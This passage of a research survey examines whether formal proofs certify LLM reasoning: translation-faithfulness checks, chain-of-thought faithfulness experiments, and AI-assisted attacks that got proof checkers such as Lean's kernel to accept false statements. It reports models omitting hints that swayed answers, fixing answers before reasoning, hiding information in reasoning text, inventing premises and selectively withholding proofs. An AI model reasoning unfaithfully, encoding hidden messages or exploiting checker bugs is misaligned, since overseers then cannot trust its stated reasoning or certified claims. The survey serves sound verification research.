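| PrOntoQA | 9,000 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 100% | 53.4% | 98.8% |

The filter removed every wrong answer, but it also left three-quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered, because a single uncertified premise is enough to block an answer.

These results would probably not carry over to ordinary documents, because the benchmarks use simple, repetitive English. Clark and Katz also made a version of the adapter for each domain, with a language model's help, and tested its rules on benchmark cases. Each version could therefore build in its benchmark's conventions, such as treating "the cat" as an individual in RuleTaker and "cat" as a class in PrOntoQA. Contracts and medical guidelines don't have such conventions.

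### The assumption behind certification

Certification depends on the assumption that every reading the grammar and the adapter derive is an admissible interpretation of the sentence. Clark and Katz found cases where this is doubtful. They compared the system's verdicts on the models' translations with the benchmarks' reference formulas and found that the system had certified 10 formulas on LongFaithCheck and 42 on PrOntoQA that disagreed with the reference.

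In five of these cases, a sentence such as "some girl saw every boy" really is ambiguous, and the benchmark recorded only one reading. In another five, the system took sentences of the form "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. All 42 cases on PrOntoQA had the form "As are not B", which the system took to mean only that not every A is B. Clark and Katz note that accuracy rises to 100% on both benchmarks if all these cases are counted as genuine ambiguities, but they concede that people would not ordinarily understand the last two kinds of sentence as the system did.

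A user cannot safely treat "some A is not P" as ambiguous in that way. Suppose the fourth premise of the original Dana example is "some partner is not on leave". If the system treats this premise like those five sentences, it certifies ¬∃y(P(y) ∧ L(y)), which means that no partner is on leave. The original proof then passes the checker, although the English premise leaves open whether Dana is on leave. The grammar permits any certified translation, but the user still has to confirm that it has the intended meaning.

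Clark and Katz also tested whether models could repair rejected formulas. They gave a model up to three attempts at each of 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck. When told only that its formula had failed, the model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. With a short diagnosis of the error, the rate rose to 22.8%. When the model was also shown the permitted readings closest to its formula, the rate was 62.6%, but the model could then succeed by copying one of them. Since the system selects those readings for their similarity to a wrong formula, the repaired formula may express a reading that the writer did not intend.

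### Translating back, and asking another model

A simpler test is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. This works if the errors in the two translations are unrelated. But a model that confuses "only" with "every" when writing the formula may confuse them again when translating it back, so the English matches even though the formula is wrong.

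A variant of this test translates the formula into English and then back into logic, and a solver compares the two formulas. The original sentence is not part of the comparison. If the first formula is wrong but the model describes it accurately, translating the description back produces the same wrong formula, which passes.

Clark and Katz compared several such tests with FOL-Proof on formulas that were either correct or contained one deliberate error. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge or translator. In clause comparison, the model checks whether the back-translated sentence covers every clause of the original without adding any.

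| Method | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: wrong rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model judges the formula directly | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Back to English, clause comparison | 53.0% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| To English and back to logic | 90.3% | 22.0% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

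The ProofWriter test used only sentences for which FOL-Proof had already certified the correct formula, so FOL-Proof's 100% result does not cover the sentences on which it abstains. The back-translation methods are adapted from published ones and would probably do better with stronger models.

A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, did better in the audit by Brunello and colleagues, who had it judge formulas so that human reviewers could start with the doubtful ones. It flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. It approved about half of all entries in FOLIO and MALLS, and more than 97% of those were right. Reviewers who followed its ranking could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy by checking a fifth of the entries, while those working in random order would need to check about three-quarters.

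That is useful for cleaning a dataset, but a deductive claim needs all its formulas to be right. Dana's claim has five. If each had a 97% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 86% of the time. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a more detailed check for Lean statements, which scores the assumptions, the conclusion and the statement as a whole. The check also reports problems such as a missing assumption or a changed quantifier, so a human reader knows what to look for.

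### Testing what the statement implies

Another way to test a formula is to check what follows from it. Suppose only auditors who signed the report are partners. If Rosa is a partner, it follows that she signed. If she is an auditor who signed, it does not follow that she is a partner. Under the mistranslated premise, the second inference is valid and the first is not.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates this check for mathematical statements in Lean. Its example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A correct formalization requires some point x in a nonempty compact set to satisfy f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set. If a model swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts a proof of this statement, but the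 proof doesn't show that f attains a maximum.

In their method, a language model writes test statements that should distinguish the sentence from altered versions, such as one with swapped quantifiers or a missing assumption. Another model translates these tests into Lean. An automatic prover then has 30 seconds for each question about what the candidate statement implies or what implies it. On a benchmark of more than 2,100 pairs, Mohammad and Sheikh report the following detection rates, with about 3% or less of the adequate statements wrongly flagged:

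| Test | Inadequate statements detected |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 11.4% |
| A prover can prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Back-translation into English | 58.9% |
| Language-model judge | 63.3% |
| Consequence tests | 89.6% |

Most of the errors in this benchmark were artificial changes of the kinds the tests were written to detect. On 384 translations that a model produced, the method's verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

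The theory behind the method is weaker than one might expect from these figures. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that two statements are equivalent if they give the same results on a rich enough set of tests. But the proof assumes this set already includes a correct formalization, which is what the user lacks. They also count a formalization as adequate if one can use Lean's mathematical library to prove it equivalent to the formalizations experts would accept. Any two theorems of the library are equivalent in this sense, because one can prove either while ignoring the other. The trivial statement about maxima is therefore adequate by their definition. In practice, the test can distinguish two true statements only because the prover may fail to prove a hard theorem from scratch in 30 seconds.

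In one reported miss, the English sentence said that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and it passed the consequence tests. But the claim is false for monoids. For example, the map that sends each pair of non-negative integers to its sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. The miss is therefore more serious than Mohammad and Sheikh suggest when they call it a difference of convention.

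The problem with equivalent theorems also affects deductive claims in ordinary English. The formula for "if all four premises are true, Dana is not on leave" is true in every situation, and so is L(d) → L(d). The two are therefore logically equivalent, although only the first expresses the claim about Dana. A useful test has to compare each premise and the conclusion separately, as FOL-Proof does.

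### Students' proofs in LeanSide

Errors in translation can also make a system reject good arguments. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets students write proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Language models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it, and Lean checks the result. Another model describes the Lean statement in English so that students can see how their step was translated. This model is not given the student's text, so it cannot simply repeat it.

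In 23 sessions with linear algebra students, the researchers collected 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 to be fully correct, 57 to contain an error and 24 to be correct but incomplete. The tool marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. It very rarely passed a proof that was wrong or incomplete.

Of the 1,020 correct steps that the tool translated adequately, it still marked 40 as wrong. In some cases the prover could not prove a valid step, often because the student had used an unusual strategy. In others, the student had not specified the type or dimensions of a variable, which a human reader would have inferred.

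Translation was much less reliable for students' incorrect steps. Experts found inadequate translations for 18 of the 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of the 117 incorrect ones. Twelve of the inadequate translations arose because the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out the transpose of a matrix. Lean rejected the resulting statement as ill-formed, so the model revised it until Lean accepted it, which corrected the slip and left the student's own claim untested. The same thing could happen with a language model's claims if another model translates them and keeps revising the translation until the checker accepts it.

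### Whether adequacy can be proved

All these methods face an objection in principle. A proof that a formula means the same as an English sentence would need a formal account of what the sentence means. That account would itself be a formalization, so one would have to prove it adequate too. Mohammad and Sheikh write that English relies on unstated conventions while Lean has exact rules, and that no program can connect the two. The objection also applies to FOL-Proof, which relies on its grammar and adapter to give the right account.

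Whether a formal statement matches the English need not be a matter of opinion. Anyone who understands English can tell that "only auditors who signed are partners" does not mean that every auditor who signed is a partner. Researchers can also examine a shared grammar once, as they would a proof checker's kernel, and use it for many sentences. But the grammar still allows readings that people would not ordinarily intend, so this examination is unfinished.

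People can read a short statement even when they cannot read its proof, which is the usual reply to the objection. The proof about Pythagorean triples is far too long to read, but its statement is a single sentence. Checking only the statement is less work, but people still make mistakes. In the LeanSide study, none of the students could have written a proof in Lean, so they judged the translations from English descriptions. They agreed with the experts on 87% of the adequately translated steps and 83% of the others. They therefore missed about one bad translation in six, though this estimate is based on only 40 bad translations identified by the experts. The errors in FOLIO and MALLS show that wrong formulas can remain even in collections that people have checked. In large Lean projects, a short statement may also depend on many definitions that the reader has to check.

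Readers may find it easier to judge a situation than a formula. Clark and Katz describe an earlier system, CLOVER, in which a solver finds a situation where one candidate formula is true and the other is false, and a language model chooses between them. A person could make that choice instead. For the premise about partners, the solver might find an office where Dana is an auditor who signed the report but is not a partner. The reader would then judge whether it is still true there that only auditors who signed are partners. Someone who has never seen a logical formula can answer yes, which rules out (A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x).

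## Experiments on whether the proof shows how the model reached its answer

A reader who has compared every formula in the Dana certificate with the English and run the checker knows that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the reader cannot tell from the certificate whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

### Three models, one proof

A checker computes its verdict only from the formal statement and the proof text, so it returns the same verdict for any two processes that emit the same statement and text. It therefore cannot distinguish a process that worked out the conclusion from the premises from one that did not, if both can emit the same text. The same is true of any other property of the process. A second, independently written kernel does not help, because it reads the same text.

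Suppose that three models all output the twelve-line Fitch-style proof that Dana is not on leave, and all three proofs pass the check. The deriving model applies the rules to the premises and gets the answer only by completing the derivation. The reciting model copies the proof from its training data and changes the name. The guessing model starts with the guess that Dana is probably at work, since most people are, and then searches for a proof of that answer.

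The models would respond differently to other inputs. If the user deletes the premise that Dana is an auditor, the deriving model reports that it can no longer reach the conclusion. The reciting model may output the old proof, which the checker now rejects at line 2. The guessing model still guesses that Dana is at work but finds no proof.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel treats even different proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. An interactive verifier gets more information than a checker because it can ask follow-up questions, but it still gives the same verdict on two models that would give the same replies. To tell such models apart, someone has to change the prompt, edit the model's reasoning and observe the effect, or look inside the network.

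### Truth, dependence and description

People who ask for "the model's reasoning" may want to know whether the claim is true, whether the answer depended on the written steps, or whether the steps describe the computation inside the network. A certificate shows that the claim is true if the premises are true and the formalization is adequate. The answer depended causally on the written steps if different steps would have changed it.

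Written steps can describe a model's computation without affecting its answer. A model might work through the Dana argument internally before it writes anything and then report the argument accurately, in which case editing the steps might not change the answer. The answer can also depend on steps that don't describe the computation. A model might use its written steps as a code, so that the answer depends on the text but not on what the text appears to mean. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can hide information in their reasoning text in this way.

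*SIFT* (2026) combines the two and calls reasoning faithful if the computation it describes causally produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) separates faithfulness from whether an observer can efficiently check each step. Because a formal proof is about as checkable as a text can be, readers can easily assume it is also faithful.

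Most of the experiments concern chain of thought, the informal reasoning a model writes before its answer. How far their results apply to formal proofs depends on what each experiment measured.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time.

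*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a broad set of academic questions. The hints included a user's opinion, data attached to the question and information that the model was not supposed to have. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young measured how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

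These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it, but final answers are also usually shorter, which leaves less room for acknowledgments.

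Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A network's computation involves a vast number of simultaneous influences, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out, so the reasoning may be incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, in which at least 80% of the relevant cases counted as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those cases, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

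They also sampled the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 samples from gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would still do so about 89% of the time. At that rate, a user who reads one sample would usually not see the hint mentioned. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference, so incompleteness does not explain every omission.

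The hint test cannot be applied in this form to formal proofs, because a Fitch-style proof has nowhere to mention a hint. If the guessing model chose its answer because a user had suggested it, it could not report this in the proof. The checker would reject a line such as "the user thinks so" because no rule allows it. Every proof that passes the checker therefore omits such influences, whatever process produced it. Testing whether a hint mattered requires removing it and seeing whether the model still makes the claim.

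### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside the network before the model has written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activations of five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages to predict the model's answers to new questions. On most tasks this probe had an AUC above 0.9, meaning that it had a better than 90% chance of scoring a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, compared with 50% for guessing.

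One of the four tasks was to decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises, and there the probe did less well:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

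Cox and colleagues explain the lower values by noting that written reasoning helps models most on this task, which suggests that they compute the answer while writing. This explanation fits the differences between tasks but not those between models, because Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and its answers were also the easiest to predict in advance. Perhaps it starts with a tentative answer that the reasoning then confirms or corrects.

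To test whether the predicted answer also influences the final one, the researchers added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In a reasoning model, however, answers rarely flipped in either case.

Some of the pushed models invented a false premise to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A proof checker would reject the bad inference, and it would also reject the invented premise if the user had fixed the list of premises beforehand. But a model that has settled on the right answer in advance can write a valid proof, so the checker would not reveal that the answer came first.

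Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 that reached a correct answer, or 23%, unfaithful. They could not see inside the models, so they relied on visible signs, most often a skipped step. A checker forces the model to fill in skipped steps, so the finished proof lacks the signs that would have made the experts suspicious, even if the model chose its answer before writing the proof.

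Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems easier to judge from its internal states than from the text alone. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how a model's internal states change as it reasons. On five datasets, four of them from FaithCoT-Bench, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 for Qwen3, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read only the text averaged 0.575. The classifier had the advantage of training on labeled examples. For the four FaithCoT-Bench datasets, those labels were the experts' judgments of the text, so the classifier's score measures agreement with the experts, not whether the text shows how the model reached its answer, which can't be observed.

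### Which steps mattered

The wording of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to which steps affected the answer, even when the reasoning as a whole did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by stopping a model just before and just after the step, having it finish 50 times from each place, and comparing how often it reached its original answer. In a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of one point, raised the probability of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

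Du and colleagues did this for answers to 180 mathematics problems and asked language models to judge from the text which steps were important. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but stayed well below the best score that measurement noise allows. Larger models, and models in thinking mode, did better on the problems mainly because they had effectively solved more of them before the first step. With thinking mode on, the share of answers that were likely to be correct throughout rose from 24% to 61%.

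Anyone can determine a line's exact logical role in a formal proof by deleting the line and running the checker again. Without line 7 of the Dana proof, which states that she is a partner, lines 9 to 12 have no support. Measuring a line's effect on the model's answer, however, requires access to the model. The guessing model would give the same answer with near certainty before line 1, so by this measure none of its lines would matter, including line 7.

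### From prompt to reasoning to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the information that decides the answer passes through the written reasoning or bypasses it. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and require three properties:

| Property | Meaning | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning determines the answer | H(A \| C) is low |
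| Completeness | Given the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 |
| Necessity | Changing the reasoning changes the answer | A depends causally on C |

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one knows the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much also knowing the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

A formal proof automatically meets the first two conditions if the model's answer always matches the proof's last line. The proof then determines the answer, so H(A | C) = 0, and the prompt can add no further information about it, so I(P; A | C) = 0. This is true of the deriving, reciting and guessing models alike, so only necessity can distinguish them. Jia and colleagues point out that necessity can't be determined from a transcript. One has to change the reasoning and observe the answer.

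Their practical measures are still rough. The researchers tested them by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Measures based on entropy and on gradients did, but one measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

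They also changed how models learn, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when the training program computes an update. They report that this made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. A similar method might work for models that write proofs, but the researchers tested it only on arithmetic, code repair and informal mathematics.

### Experiments with formal proofs

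Direct tests of whether a formal proof reflects how a model reached its answer are hard to find. The closest is *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, which mainly studies whether models distort the premises. In one condition, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were given each problem twice, once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false, and could report failure. Each instruction fixed the answer before the model wrote a proof, so every accepted proof was a justification after the fact.

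The proofs were almost as reliable when the experimenters assigned the answer as when the models chose it. With assigned answers, 88% to 100% of the models' definite verdicts were correct, compared with 94% to 98% when they chose their own, but the models reported failure in roughly half to three-quarters of the assigned runs. A proof written after the answer is fixed can therefore still be reliable. The experiment does not show how the models arrived at the answers they chose freely.

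In two cases, DeepSeek-R1's informal reasoning included steps that left no trace in its proof. In the first, the conclusion was about a design *by* Max. The model reinterpreted this as a design that Max adores and decided that the answer was uncertain, but its final verdict was "true", with a proof that Lean accepted. In the second, the model noted that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial" and then used that reading. A user who had only the proof would know less about how the model reached its answer than one who read the informal reasoning, even though that reasoning is unreliable.

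*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes an experiment whose design would suit formal proofs. It uses small models trained on chains of three symbolic expressions, where the middle one is the reasoning step and the last is the solution. Both step-by-step reasoning and an explanation after the fact can produce a consistent chain, so the test replaces the middle expression with one that conflicts with the first. A model that reasons in steps answers from the altered middle expression, while one that skips steps answers from the first.

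In the Dana proof, an experimenter could change line 7 to say that she is *not* a partner and let the model continue. If it still answers that she is not on leave, the line may have played no part in its answer. But a model that reasons carefully might disregard the line because it contradicts the premises. Cox and colleagues raise this problem for chains of thought, noting that users arguably want a model to keep the right answer despite a planted mistake, even though doing so counts as unfaithful. This problem does not arise in the same way for small models trained on artificial chains as it does for a general assistant.

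Some research on formal proofs uses "faithful" to describe how one text matches another. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, a Lean proof is faithful if it follows an ordinary-language proof from Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence. Scripts can check that the steps come in the same order and cite the same earlier results. Such checks would help a user who wants the certificate to match a model's prose explanation, but both texts could still have been written to justify a guess.

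### Computing the answer from the proof

A system can guarantee that the answer depends on the proof by not letting the model state an answer separately. The model writes a proof, a checker accepts it, and a separate program outputs the last line as the answer. A different last line would produce a different answer, so the design makes the proof necessary. Systems in which a solver derives the answer from a model's translation of the problem have the same property.

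At each step, PROOF-R1, the model in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), can reuse a conclusion only after a verifier has accepted it. In one problem, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, and he has no raw talent. If he is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. He achieves success. The untrained version of the model relied on an unsupported conclusion and answered that he stays humble. PROOF-R1 first concluded that he is dedicated. After the verifier accepted this, the model used it to conclude that he does not stay humble.

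*Moxia* (2026) describes a system that goes further by leaving the mathematics to conventional programs. The program that computes an answer also records its steps, and another component turns the record into an explanation. That component has no access to the problem, so it cannot add steps of its own. In a test, 4,770 of 4,780 correct answers came with such an explanation. For one query, the language model contributed only "n=7 k=3". The explanation is faithful to the program's computation, but it does not cover why the language model translated the question into those values.

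The same limit applies when the model writes the proof. The guessing model can decide on an answer and build a proof to match, so the answer the program releases depends on a proof that was chosen to fit the guess. This is harmless for a single question with consistent premises, because no valid proof leads to a false answer. If the premises contradict each other, any answer can be proved, and the guess decides the result. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found contradictory premises in seven FOLIO problems.

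A more common difficulty is that the model can select which proofs to return. Suppose a manager asks which of ten employees can be proved available from the premises, and the model returns valid proofs for six. Checking those proofs does not show whether the model tried and failed to prove the other four available or withheld proofs it could have written.

A model may also satisfy the rule without solving the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives the example "find all real x such that x² = 4". A prover can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4", which Lean accepts even though it only restates the question. The paper's system therefore lets the prover add a new answer only when all the suggested answers are whole numbers or decimals, and the new answer must be of the same type.

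### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Another kind of certificate, from cryptography, does concern the computation that produced the output. A provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the network's weights without revealing them. With each output, the provider supplies a proof that the committed network produced it from the given input. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, keeps the weights hidden in every proof.

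The argument from identical texts does not apply here, because the verifier receives evidence about the computation as well as its result. If the model that derives the answer and the model that guesses it are different networks, their proofs refer to different commitments, so a proof from one cannot be presented as a proof from the other. But both proofs are valid, and each certifies a long series of multiplications and additions without showing whether they amount to derivation, recall or guesswork.

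In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to reward models, which are networks that score other models' answers. For models with one to eight billion parameters, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. They state that the proof does not show that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. The proof covers a version of the network with rounded arithmetic rather than the original, and the two agreed on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons. In their tests, an ordinary inference proof remained valid when they changed details such as which request a score belonged to, so their system also checks those details.

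*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a faster protocol than zkLLM, an earlier system. The paper reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B. The new protocol commits to the computation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network, so a single check covers only a small part of the computation.

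Such proofs could support other evidence about how a model reaches its answers. If researchers had found how a network handles deductive questions, a cryptographic proof could assure users that their answers came from that network and not a cheaper substitute.

### When process matters

Once a proof has passed the checker, how it was found is irrelevant to the claim, and a user who also demanded the right process would throw away valid proofs. In some systems, there may not even be a clear answer to how "the model" found the proof. The prover in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) prompts a language model for many small proof commands, with instructions not to explain them, and uses Isabelle to reject the bad ones. When the search stalls, the prover adds commands from fixed templates. The finished proof can therefore combine suggestions from several requests with lines that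 no language model wrote.

How a model reaches its answers matters when people use its checked claims to predict whether its unchecked claims are true. Suppose a model answers 1,000 deductive questions, 80% of them correctly, and supplies accepted proofs for 600 answers, all of which are correct. The 200 errors are then all among the other 400 answers, so the model is right on only half of those. A user who saw the 600 accepted proofs and concluded that the model reasons well enough to be trusted without proofs would be badly mistaken.

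People could instead check a random sample of the uncertified answers to estimate their error rate, without knowing how the model reached them. This works as long as future questions resemble the sample and the model does not behave differently when it expects a check. When either condition fails, it helps to know how the model works. A record of accurate answers does not provide that knowledge, since a more accurate model can give less faithful reasoning. On a set of mathematics questions in FaithCoT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was 88.6% accurate and LLaMA3.1-8B was 75.3% accurate, but experts judged 26% of Qwen's reasoning unfaithful, compared with 22% of LLaMA's.

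Users without access to the network can still vary the question. Dana's claim needs all four premises, so if a user deletes any one of them, the conclusion no longer follows, and a small countermodel proves this. A model that no longer makes the claim in any of the four cases is unlikely to be repeating a memorized proof. Its answers depend on the premises, but they may not depend on the lines of the proof.

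## Attempts to make proof checkers accept false statements

People usually show that a proof assistant has a soundness bug by getting it to accept a proof of False, the contradiction written as ⊥ in Fitch-style proofs. False entails everything because no situation makes it true, so anyone who has a proof of it can add a step and prove that Dana is on leave, that she is not, or any other claim. If a prover can exploit even one bug of this kind, the proof assistant's acceptance of its proofs is no evidence that their conclusions are true.

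In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of false statements that proof checkers would accept, with expert tips and about 72 hours of compute. The model found seven in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, two in nanoda, a separate Lean checker written in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker written mostly in Lean itself. Stérin cautioned that the tips for Rocq were more precise, so the counts should not be used to rank the systems. Finding none in Lean's kernel also did not show that it was free of bugs. By August 10, Lean's developers had fixed five soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it, and people had used AI to find or exploit at least two of them.

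### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. These details come from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

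The bug concerned nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, such as a list. For example, a family tree might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel processes such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its components mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the definition supplied for it. That expression could therefore break Lean's typing rules, which was enough to prove False. The part of Lean that translates what users write does check such expressions, so the proof had to run a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

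Nanoda did check that expression, but the old version had an unrelated bug. An expression that extracts one component from a structure, such as the first number of a pair, also names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. For the expression that Lean's kernel did not inspect, Kumar's proof used one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

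Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had recently become available.

Kumar knew that his proof was invalid. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, signed by Max and Thomas, reports that he used the bug "cheekily" to launch his company, which uses Candle, a verified checker he co-authored. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick. The case shows that a person with AI assistance could get a false theorem past two kernels, but it is not evidence that a model tried to deceive its user.

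Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, comments on the case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and acknowledges that people have found such bugs in Isabelle.

### Other bugs from the same summer

Three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean's developers released a fix for a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting the bug requires a malicious program that runs in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

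This restriction matters to users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator exports the proof as data and checks it where the supplier's programs cannot interfere. Hulin's bug does not affect it, but the Collatz bug does, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns. The release notes for August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list both bugs and three more:

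| Fault | Could it fool comparator with Lean's kernel alone? |
|---|---|
| Some definitions could contain free variables (Hulin's bug) | no |
| The kernel did not check some arguments in nested types (the Collatz bug) | yes |
| The kernel did not recognize every expression that may stand for Prop, the type of statements | yes |
| Names in a proof could clash with names that the kernel generates for nested types | no |
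| The module system had a soundness bug | no |

The notes describe one further fix as a possible soundness issue and several others as extra checks that harden the kernel.

Hulin's bug resembles the error of citing a line inside a closed subproof in a Fitch-style proof. A free variable in Lean is a temporary name, for instance for an assumption, that has a meaning only within part of a proof. A finished definition that still contains one relies on something no longer in force.

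### A contradiction outside the kernel

Lean users can also settle a question by running a compiled program and recording the result as an axiom, as Szeider's tool does. If the compiled program behaves differently from its logical definition, the axiom can be false.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes such a disagreement in the function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The company derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and Lean displayed its usual check marks next to the result. Trail of Bits found the problem while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

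The theorem does follow from the false axiom, so the kernel made no error here. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

### Listing axioms

A user can expose the false Fermat proof by having Lean list the axioms it depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms. The false proof's list contained a fourth, which came from running compiled code.

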